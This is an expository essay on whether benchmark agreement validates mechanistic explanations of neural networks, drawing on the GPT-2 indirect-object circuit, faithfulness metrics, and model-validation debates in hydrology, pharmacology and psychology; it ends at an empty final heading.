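# Whether benchmark agreement can validate mechanistic explanations of model behaviour

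## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what agreement measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training process sets. Developers design this process but, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they seldom know what procedure the trained network follows. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how the parts work together.

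Researchers usually defend a mechanistic explanation by pointing to benchmark agreement, a measured match between what the explanation predicts and a fixed set of observations or reference answers. It is not obvious what such a match proves. This matters in practice because researchers hope to use these explanations to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and to predict what the systems will do in untested situations.

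### Outputs and mechanisms

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two ways of studying a network. Behavioural study treats the network as a black box and records its outputs on a finite set of test inputs. Mechanistic study examines the network's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

An explanation can match a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model produces them, even on very simple tasks. On a clock face, for example, nine plus five makes two. A person might add the numbers and subtract twelve. Researchers trained a small network on sums of this type and only later discovered that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as waves. Both methods give the right answer, so nobody could tell from a list of correct answers which one was used.

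A richer example, and the most studied in this field, is indirect object identification. Given the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader expects "Mary" next. The task is named for Mary's role as the indirect object of the last clause, whose subject is John. GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, usually predicts "Mary" too.

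Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured how reliably it does so in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The network computes a score called a logit for every possible next word, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The team's main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

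All of this is behavioural description. One could add prompts indefinitely and still have no account of how the network arrives at "Mary".

### The 2023 circuit

GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each word of the prompt, and each of its 12 layers adds to the numbers in every list. The main parts of a layer are multilayer perceptrons, which work on one word position at a time, and 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that word and the words before it, collects information from the heavily weighted ones, and adds the result to that position's list. The network predicts the next word from the list at the final "to", so attention heads must carry the information that singles out "Mary" to that position.

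Wang and colleagues claimed to have found the heads that do this. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour, and theirs has 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes do most of the work:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They give weight to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at "to". They pick up that signal and lower the weight that the name-mover heads give to "John".
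- **Name-mover heads** also act at "to". They give weight to the earlier names and copy what they find there into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The algorithm finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Two of the remaining classes of attention heads detect the repetition in another way. A further class, the negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely, and the team could only speculate why. The last class, the backup name movers, takes over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

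Researchers still use the circuit and GPT-2 small as a test case, although the circuit is old by the standards of the field and the model is far smaller than current systems. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to compare prompts the network gets right with prompts it gets wrong.

### Interventions

Observing that an attention head gives weight to "Mary" shows a correlation. To find out whether the head affects the model's behaviour, researchers intervene by changing an internal state of the network and recording what happens.

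One way is to remove a component, which is called ablation. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the component's average output. So they replaced the output with its average over prompts that used the same template but had three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"). This average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name occurred twice.

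The other way is to replace a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. Applied to the example, it goes like this:

1. Run the network on an altered prompt, say one where Mary gives the drink, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with the saved output.
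3. See how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has moved.
4. Repeat for every head of interest.

If the difference drops, the head was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers can also do the reverse and insert activity from the original prompt into the altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. Inserting altered activity shows whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while inserting original activity shows whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. The results also depend on how the prompt is altered. Changing only who gives the drink identifies the parts that track the indirect object, while changing all the names identifies nearly everything the task needs.

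Wang and colleagues built their case mostly on a narrower version of replacement, which alters only what one head sends to one chosen destination. Starting at the output and working backwards, they first found three heads that strongly and directly raised the logit difference. On average, these heads put a weight of 0.59 on the right name. When the team simulated each head giving its full weight to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team therefore called these heads "name movers". They then looked for heads that influenced the name movers and found four. Overwriting those four shifted the name movers' weight back towards the first "John", so the team called them "S-inhibition" heads.

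They also tested a prediction of the account. If the network identifies the subject by its repetition, repeating the other name should make errors more likely. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but the team conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing anything about the circuit.

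The team acknowledges in the paper that its account has gaps. It left the multilayer perceptrons intact throughout, and the network cannot do the task if every perceptron after the first layer is removed. The circuit's 26 heads therefore work alongside much that the account does not explain. The team discovered the backups when it disabled all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

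### The faithfulness ratio

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network itself computes. To measure it for a circuit, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The basic ratio is:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full-network score − ablated score)

The full-network score comes from the untouched network, the circuit score from the network with only the circuit left working, and the ablated score from the network with every component disabled. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because a value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and a value of 1 means it produces the same logit difference as the whole network. The ratio is still used, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

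Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full network has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.5, and the circuit 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and the circuit is said to recover 80% of the behaviour. The ratio can also exceed 1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) explains that some heads work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full network.

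Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula that omits the ablated score. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the network's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%. Other measures exist, and even this one depends on how the remaining components are disabled. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that some other ways of disabling them give scores above 100% or below 0%.

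Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues did not rely on faithfulness alone. They also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole network, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two stayed close when the heads were picked at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal would make the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, on a scale where the intact network scores 3.56. So a circuit with 87% faithfulness can still behave very differently from its network when certain heads are removed from both.

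### Three kinds of agreement

When people say that an explanation agrees with the evidence, they may have any of three comparisons in mind.

**Data fit** compares a model's predictions with observations of the thing it represents. An epidemic model fits the data if its curve follows the reported cases. An explanation of a network can fit too, as when the repetition account correctly predicted that a second "Mary" would cause trouble. Sharkey and colleagues treat good predictions about the network's behaviour as the basic test of an explanation. If somebody uses GPT-2 small as a model of human readers, however, the fact that both say "Mary" is data fit between the network and people, and it has no bearing on which heads produce that answer.

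**Faithfulness** measures how closely a circuit's output matches that of the network containing it, regardless of whether the network's output is correct. If the network wrongly prefers "John" on some prompt, a faithful circuit should too.

**Recovery** compares the output of a discovery method with an existing reference mechanism. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that goes through a network's connections one by one and deletes those it can remove with little change to the output. They checked it against circuits that people had found by hand. On a task where the network must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the published circuit. Recovery is mainly evidence about the method, and it is only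 as good as the reference, since a published circuit is itself a hypothesis. Networks whose mechanism is known by construction are a more reliable reference. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform the indirect-object task using a circuit they had chosen in advance.

A method can do well on recovery and still produce unfaithful circuits, because the few connections it misses can be the ones that matter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) examined a fast approximate method that does well on recovery because its circuits share many components with reference circuits. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections.

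### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers who build computer simulations have separate words for activities that people often lump together as "checking the model." Suppose they are simulating floods on a river.

- **Verification** is checking that the software computes what the model's equations say. A programmer who finds a misplaced minus sign is doing verification, and need never look at the river.
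- **Calibration** is adjusting the model's parameters until it fits data, for instance changing the assumed roughness of the river bed until the simulated water levels match last year's flood.
- **Validation** is testing whether the model represents its target well enough for its purpose, with data not used to build it. A flood from a different year would do, and how close is close enough depends on what the model is for.

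These terms apply fairly well to circuits. Checking that the code overwrites the intended heads is verification. Choosing how large a circuit to keep is a form of calibration. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits across tasks, they took the smallest circuit for each task that reached 85% faithfulness. This is a sensible way to choose, but the 85% cannot also count as a test result because the circuits were selected to reach it.

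The 87% that Wang and colleagues report falls between calibration and validation. They searched for the circuit and scored it on prompts from the same 15 templates, so the figure mostly measures how well the account fits the kind of sentence used to develop it. Their prompts with a second "Mary" come closer to validation. On those, the S-inhibition heads also gave weight to the repeated "Mary", which the account had not covered. Mueller and colleagues guard against part of the problem by scoring circuits on a private test set, whose names and objects do not occur in the public data.

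Fresh prompts still test outputs, but a mechanistic explanation makes claims about more than outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters, showing what it does, and showing how the components depend on one another. The indirect-object account makes all three kinds of claim, but the faithfulness ratio depends only on the list of heads. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token" would make the explanation nonsense and leave the score at 87%. The support for the labels comes from separate experiments on copying and attention, and a different circuit might score just as well. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and a high score can encourage this mistake. Which of data fit, faithfulness and recovery, if any, shows that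 the network actually uses the claimed mechanism?

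## Why a mechanistic model must fit the data and why fitting is not enough

Data fit, faithfulness and recovery can each leave open which mechanism is at work, and not only in neural networks. Hydrologists, ecologists and pharmacologists have argued about this problem for decades because they also build mechanistic models, meaning models whose parts and interactions should correspond to the ones that produce the phenomenon. *From FAIR to CURE* (Sauro, Agmon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of signalling inside a cell, which specifies the proteins and the enzymes that switch them between states.

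The argument goes like this:

1. A mechanistic model, together with assumptions about the conditions and the measurements, implies what the system will do over some range and to within some tolerance.
2. If the system does something else within that range, by more than the tolerance, then the model or one of the assumptions is false or leaves something out.
3. Different mechanisms can imply the same observations.
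4. So a match with those observations does not show which of these mechanisms is at work.

A mechanistic model therefore has to fit, but a good fit does not establish the mechanism. Both claims need some care.

### What a bad fit shows

Modellers treat a bad fit as grounds for rejecting a mechanistic hypothesis. In the procedure that *Hybrid modelling for stroke care* describes, researchers turn the hypothesis into equations, adjust the unknown parameters within physiologically realistic limits, and reject the hypothesis if a statistical test shows that the remaining mismatch with the data is too large.

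But a mismatch only shows that something is wrong somewhere. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) illustrate this with someone who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home. The promise looks false until the visitor learns that the person's mother has died, which shows that it was incomplete rather than false.

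Scientific models also depend on unstated assumptions. A groundwater model, for example, needs a figure for how easily water passes through the rock. Hydrologists usually measure this on a small scale and then apply it to blocks that may be kilometres across. If the model gets the water level wrong, the error may be in the theory of flow, that figure or another supporting assumption. Comparing the model with data tests all of these together, so a mismatch does not show which part failed. *Empirical agreement in model validation* (Jebeile and Barberousse, 2016) calls this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

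Sometimes a model seems wrong because researchers have misinterpreted the data. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, mentions a team that spent two months re-analysing a model before discovering that they had made this mistake.

A mechanistic model may also fit poorly because it is deliberately idealised. The textbook formula for the time an object takes to fall from height h is t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It gives about two seconds for a drop of 20 metres, which is close for a steel ball but badly wrong for a feather, because the formula ignores air resistance. The error for the feather is not evidence against Newton's laws. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that modellers may even leave out a process they know to be operating, to learn how much it contributes. In that case a poor fit is informative rather than a failure.

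This is why the argument refers to a stated range and tolerance. The falling-body formula has to fit only where its user claims that air hardly matters, and the user should make that claim before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could protect any model from any evidence by narrowing the range after every failure.

When data are noisy, a correct mechanistic model can predict worse than a method with no mechanism in it. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, tested this on ecological systems. For the simulated data, they knew the correct equations and the true parameter values. When they fitted the equations to noisy data with common statistical techniques, they often got parameters far from the true ones. Simple methods that used no mechanistic model made better forecasts than the fitted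 equations.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, blamed the fitting procedure for the true model's weaker forecasts. The procedure can give biased estimates when a system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. They showed that a simple change to the statistics gave better results, but they also found that in the long run even forecasts made with the true parameter values were worse than those made with the biased ones.

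Far enough ahead, a chaotic model's forecast is almost uncorrelated with the actual population, even if both vary around the same average with the same standard deviation, σ. The model's typical error is then √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. Predicting the average every year uses no ecology, yet its typical error is smaller, at σ.

A mechanistic model therefore needs to fit the data only within its tolerance, after researchers have allowed for errors in measurement and estimation. It need not fit better than every alternative, and a black box that forecasts better does not refute it.

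### What a good fit leaves open

Suppose the visitor calls again, finds the person at home working on the paper, and concludes that it must be raining. The visitor could be wrong, because the person might also work at home in good weather. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and Oreskes and colleagues say modellers make it whenever they treat a successful prediction as proof that a model is true.

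One could object that certainty is an unreasonable standard, since no scientific theory is ever certain. Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement can support a model by degrees, and that more varied successes give more support. Rykiel still thinks that they and others apply the wrong standard, since validation can simply mean that a model meets stated criteria for a stated use. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the problem remains even if we don't require certainty, because sometimes the data do not favour one mechanism over another at all. For example, similarities between the animals of Africa and South America were an early argument for continental drift, but geologists considered vanished land bridges an equally good explanation.

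Errors can also cancel. Suppose only half of a swallowed drug reaches the blood, and the body clears the drug from one litre of blood per hour. A modeller who wrongly assumes all of it reaches the blood will infer from measured blood levels that the body clears two litres per hour. The model will then predict the correct average concentration for every dose patients swallow. The mistake becomes apparent only if someone injects the drug, because the model then predicts half the real concentration.

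Calibration makes such cancellation more likely, because the modeller keeps adjusting parameters until the errors offset each other. Some hydrologists guard against this by calibrating on one part of the data and testing on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does poorly on the test and the modellers adjust the parameters again, which turns the test data into more calibration data. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

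The record of such models is poor. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater forecasts. None of the models had accurately predicted the future, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in conditions. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) cites limited evidence that in 20–30% of groundwater analyses, later data overturn the basic picture of the system behind the model.

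### How a drug leaves the body

A small example shows exactly which data can separate two mechanisms. Suppose the liver removes a drug from the blood, and let C be the drug's concentration. Consider two accounts of how fast removal goes:

- **Linear elimination:** rate = (Vmax/Km) × C. Doubling the concentration doubles the rate, without limit.
- **Saturable elimination:** rate = Vmax × C/(Km + C). An enzyme breaks the drug down and can work only so fast. Vmax is its top speed, and Km is the concentration at which it runs at half that speed.

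Dividing the linear rate by the saturable rate gives 1 + C/Km, so the disagreement depends only on how C compares with Km. With invented values of 10 mg per litre per hour for Vmax and 10 mg per litre for Km, the rates are:

| Concentration (mg/L) | Linear rate | Saturable rate | Linear ÷ saturable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (0.05 Km) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 5 (0.5 Km) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 (Km) | 10 | 5.0 | 2 |
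| 50 (5 Km) | 50 | 8.3 | 6 |

Suppose elimination is saturable, but researchers have tested only low doses, with concentrations up to 0.5 mg per litre. The linear equation is then off by at most 5%, or about 2.5% if they calibrate it by slightly lowering its rate constant. A blood test with a 10% random error would hide this discrepancy. Averaging would help, but it would take about 100 measurements to reduce that error to 1%. With enough data of the same kind, researchers could eventually detect the discrepancy, provided the errors are random.

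Testing at high doses would distinguish linear from saturable elimination much faster, and a few blood samples after one large dose would be enough. Under linear elimination, the concentration halves every 0.69 hours, whatever its starting value. Under saturable elimination, the time to halve from a starting concentration C₀ is (Km × ln 2 + C₀/2)/Vmax, which is 0.72 hours from 0.5 mg per litre and 3.2 hours from 50 mg per litre.

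The half-life of phenytoin, a drug for epilepsy, lengthens as the dose goes up. *Antiepileptic drugs in critically ill patients* gives an average half-life of 24 hours, with a range of 7 to 40 hours.

Mistaking saturable elimination for linear can be dangerous. With the same invented values, a patient who receives the drug continuously at 5 mg per litre of blood per hour settles at a concentration of 10 mg per litre, and a linear model calibrated on this patient fits perfectly. If the doctor then raises the dose by half, the linear model predicts 15 mg per litre, but the concentration climbs to 30. *New Methods Used in Pharmacokinetics and Therapeutic Monitoring* gives phenytoin's target range as 10–20 mg per litre, and patients above it often slur their speech and lose coordination.

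### Gaps that more data cannot close

Suppose instead that researchers only ever observe the drug at a constant 50 mg per litre, where the body removes 8.3 mg per litre per hour. Three models fit this observation exactly: saturable elimination with the values above, saturable elimination with a Vmax of 20 and a Km of 70, and linear elimination with a rate constant of one sixth per hour. More measurements at 50 mg per litre could not rule out any of the three, however many there were and however precise.

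*Analysis of a Compartmental Model of Endogenous Immunoglobulin G Metabolism* gives a real example of this. Immunoglobulin G is an antibody, and researchers can follow a radioactively labelled dose of it through the body while the total amount in the blood stays the same. They cannot recover the Vmax and Km of the model's saturable step from one such record, even if they know the total amount, but they can recover both by comparing records taken at different total amounts.

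In that case, varying the concentration solves the problem. For some questions even that is useless. Suppose two enzymes break down the drug, with the same Km but different top speeds, V₁ and V₂. Their combined rate is

V₁ × C/(Km + C) + V₂ × C/(Km + C) = (V₁ + V₂) × C/(Km + C).

This is the equation for a single enzyme with top speed V₁ + V₂. The concentration of the drug in the blood would be identical at every dose and every moment whether the two enzymes split the work equally, split it nine to one, or only one of them existed. To find out which is true, someone has to block one enzyme and measure how much elimination remains.

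| Measurements | Linear or saturable? | One enzyme or two with the same Km? |
|---|---|---|
| Low doses only | Only with many precise measurements | Never |
| One constant concentration | Never | Never |
| A wide range of doses | Yes | Never |
| A wide range of doses, with and without one enzyme blocked | Yes | Yes |

The same thing happens when two substances compete to bind to the same receptor, a molecule on a cell. An experimenter can keep one substance at a fixed concentration, vary the other and plot how much of it binds. *Classical structural identifiability methodology applied to low-dimensional dynamic systems in receptor theory* shows that two points on this curve determine the total number of receptors. They determine how tightly the varied substance binds only if the experimenter already knows how tightly its competitor binds, and adding more points does not change this.

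Different circuits can fit the same neural network about equally well, so a high score may not be enough to identify the correct one. Testing more prompts of the same type can reduce noise in the score, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs on all such prompts.

### When agreement counts

Agreement is sometimes strong evidence for one part of a model. Jebeile and Barberousse argue that this depends on how well the other parts are supported. In one of their examples, researchers simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder and found that the swirls looked like those in a laboratory experiment. The equations of fluid flow had already passed many tests, so the researchers took the match as evidence for the least certain part, the numerical method used to solve them.

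Jebeile and Barberousse contrast this with a 1992 model of traffic jams. Its simulated drivers speed up when the gap to the next car exceeds a fixed distance and slow down otherwise. The model is useful for predicting jams, but its rules conflict with what sociologists know about drivers, so nobody takes a correct prediction as evidence that people drive that way.

Well-tested theory is also a reason to trust a model beyond the data. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) note in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that matching past observations is not by itself evidence about quantities that nobody has observed. They consider predictions of such quantities defensible when a reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, forms the core of the model and the modellers use the less reliable parts only within the range where they have tested them.

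Researchers know a neural network's arithmetic exactly, whereas hydrologists don't have exact knowledge of an aquifer. But explanations of neural networks refer to larger units such as "name movers", and there is no well-tested theory of those. Researchers therefore cannot use established theory to support an explanation that scores well, as they could with the fluid simulation.

### Held-out data, risky predictions, simplicity and rivals

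The most common way to test a model more strictly than by its fit to the data at hand is to hold some data back. Sauro and colleagues recommend this because it catches models that have fitted chance features of the calibration data. The result depends on how the data are split. If researchers hold back a random fifth of their low-dose measurements, linear and saturable elimination will both pass. If they calibrate on low doses and test on high ones, linear elimination fails. Sauro and colleagues suggest a similar test for heart models, calibrating with recordings of the heart's response to stimulation at one site and then predicting its response to stimulation at another. No split can distinguish the one-enzyme and two-enzyme accounts, because they make the same predictions at every dose.

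Others put their faith in risky predictions, which would probably fail if the explanation were false. Probability theory shows why these are worth more. After a result comes in,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true),

where A and B are rival explanations. A half-life of 3.2 hours at a high dose is just what saturable elimination predicts and almost impossible under linear elimination, so the odds shift enormously. For one enzyme against two, the fraction is exactly 1 and the odds stay where they were. A prediction can be as bold as one likes and still do nothing to separate two explanations that both make it.

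The stripes of the angelfish *Pomacanthus* show how much support a risky prediction can give a mechanism. In 1952 Alan Turing proposed that patterns on animals arise from chemicals that react with each other as they spread through tissue. According to Jebeile and Barberousse, nothing in established biology implied that these chemicals existed, so the model looked like a convenient fiction. In 1995 two biologists found that a computer version of the model correctly predicted how the angelfish's stripes rearrange after a disturbance, and they concluded that the mechanism was viable. Jebeile and Barberousse think the match was such strong evidence partly because nobody had another convincing explanation. "Viable" seems the right word, since the match showed that such a process could make the stripes but did not identify the chemicals.

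Simplicity is a weaker guide. A standard way to apply it is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. Linear elimination has one parameter and saturable elimination has two, so if both fit the low-dose data equally well, the linear model wins by 2 points. In the example it is the false one. With enough data the saturable model's slightly better fit would outweigh the penalty. A second enzyme with the same Km would never improve the fit, however, so the criterion would go on preferring one enzyme whatever the liver contained.

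Preferring simpler models makes sense for prediction, because extra parameters tend to fit noise, but it is hard to defend simplicity as evidence about mechanisms. Oreskes and colleagues see little empirical support for the idea that simple accounts are more likely to be true, and trace scientists' attachment to it largely to seventeenth-century theology.

Comparing a model directly with its rivals is more useful, partly because it shows researchers which experiment to run next. The table of elimination rates, for example, shows that they should test the high doses. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* proposes a strict version of this comparison for models that predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. Researchers would compare each mechanistic model with a black-box model of the same size, using the same training data, tuning and amount of computation,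 and measure how much better the mechanistic model predicts held-out results.

A clear win would show that the biological rules carry useful information, but not that they are the right rules, because a different set might win by as much. A draw would not refute them either, as the chaotic populations show. A comparison can only include rivals that somebody has thought of. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy agreed well with observation for centuries before Copernicus proposed a rival.

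### Adequate for what?

Parker objects to the idea of confirming a model. Most models contain assumptions known to be false, so it makes little sense to gather evidence that the whole model is true. The idea can also do harm, because people who think a model is reliable in general will trust it on questions where its simplifications matter.

Parker proposes testing a different claim, that the model is adequate for a purpose. A model can be adequate in a single instance, if using it happens to achieve the purpose, or, more usefully, for a type of use, if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a storm surge model might be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to know whether the sea will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours, provided they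 follow their normal procedure in a climate like today's.

On this view, errors that cancel reliably in a model's intended use are not a defect. The modeller who misjudged how much of a drug reaches the blood has a model that is adequate for prescribing pills but dangerous for prescribing injections, where the errors no longer cancel.

A direct test tries the model in the use it is meant for. This is often impossible or unwise. Testing a model of radioactive fallout directly, for example, would mean waiting for a nuclear accident. Researchers can instead test the model on other materials in other places, but good results on flat ground may be weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills. So past agreement has to be relevant to the new use as well as plentiful, and showing that it is relevant takes further argument.

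This approach can still require modellers to care about mechanisms. Parker argues that accurate representation can itself be a model's purpose, and that a purpose can include getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons. A mechanistic explanation has that sort of purpose, so it needs evidence about the parts as well as the output. The indirect-object circuit may be adequate for predicting GPT-2 small's next word on ordinary prompts but inadequate for predicting what the network will do without particular heads.

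## Whether a network that predicts a phenomenon explains it

Scientists train networks to predict phenomena such as disease, river flow and human decisions. Many then study how the network works, hoping to learn how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an explanation of the network need not explain the phenomenon, even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly.

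### From explanation to network to world

Oh and Jin write the reasoning as a chain, in which each arrow means "approximates":

f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes. For a lung disease, the input might be a chest X-ray and the outcome whether the patient is ill. The network h learns to predict those outcomes, and g is an explanation of h, such as a map of the image regions that most affect h's output.

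Researchers measure a network's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither comparison uses information about how the phenomenon produces those outcomes, so neither can show whether the network arrives at its predictions in the same way, however high the scores are. A more detailed explanation, such as a circuit, only adds detail about the network.

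Oh and Jin work through three cases, in which the network agrees with the phenomenon over a wider and wider range.

In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The team confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so a marker could indicate an image's source. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but they presented the markers just as they presented cloudy areas in the lungs. It took knowledge of radiology to see that only the cloudy areas were related to the disease.

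Suppose that in every hospital researchers can reach, sick patients are X-rayed in a different position from healthy ones. A network that detects position and a network that detects lung damage then make the same predictions for every available patient, so they get the same score on every accuracy test. Testing at another hospital helps only if position doesn't track disease there. A single sick patient X-rayed in the healthy patients' position would be enough to distinguish the two networks, but no such patient is available. Researchers would have to edit an image to add the disease, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either way, they need to know something about the phenomenon that they can't learn from the network or its explanation.

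Suppose two networks match a phenomenon on every possible input without using a shortcut, but only one works as the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the network that works as the phenomenon does, and takes its explanation as a description of the world, is right only by luck, because the other network would have scored equally well. The two ways of doing clock-face sums are an example.

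One reply is to build the network so that its parts must match the known causal steps. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network could describe the phenomenon, but the researcher would have put the structure in rather than learned it from the scores. The constraint also doesn't determine how the network carries out each step. If the network has to assess lung damage before it gives a diagnosis, it can't use position instead, but it may still assess the damage in a way that resembles nothing in the disease.

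### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism that produces a phenomenon, from a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce it. The biologists who called Turing's account of angelfish stripes "viable" made a how-possibly claim.

Oh and Jin think reliability and faithfulness can never establish a how-actually explanation on their own. They add that even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test it on the phenomenon. Otherwise the markers on the X-rays would count as a hypothesis about COVID-19.

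Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, may reply that none of this matters as long as the network predicts correctly. Oh and Jin agree when the goal is prediction. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without modelling how the protein folds, and biologists find it extremely useful. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, cite it as proof that a good simulator need not explain anything. But as the X-ray case shows, a record of reliability covers only the conditions in which the network has been tested, and knowing the mechanism is one way to judge whether the network will be reliable in others.

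### Centaur

The dispute over Centaur, a network that predicts what people do in psychology experiments, concerns the same distinction. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each example is a written record of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and usually what happened next. The training adjusted a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, so that the model assigned a higher probability to the recorded choices.

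The team held back 10% of the participants for testing and scored the network by negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The team compared the network with Llama without the extra training and with 14 cognitive and statistical models from the research literature. These included prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses, and several models of learning from rewards.

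| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

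The other rows of the table cover new experiments. In the "two-step task", people choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then choose an alien there who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 includes this version, and the team tested Centaur on one with magic carpets. The three-option test extends a two-option gambling task from the training data. Psych-101 has no logical reasoning experiments, and the team found no cognitive model that would carry over to them.

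The comparison gave Centaur an advantage, because Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the prompt to adapt to their habits, while each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did. They describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave the theory itself to future research. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), their first draft went further and presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition.

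### The missing mechanism

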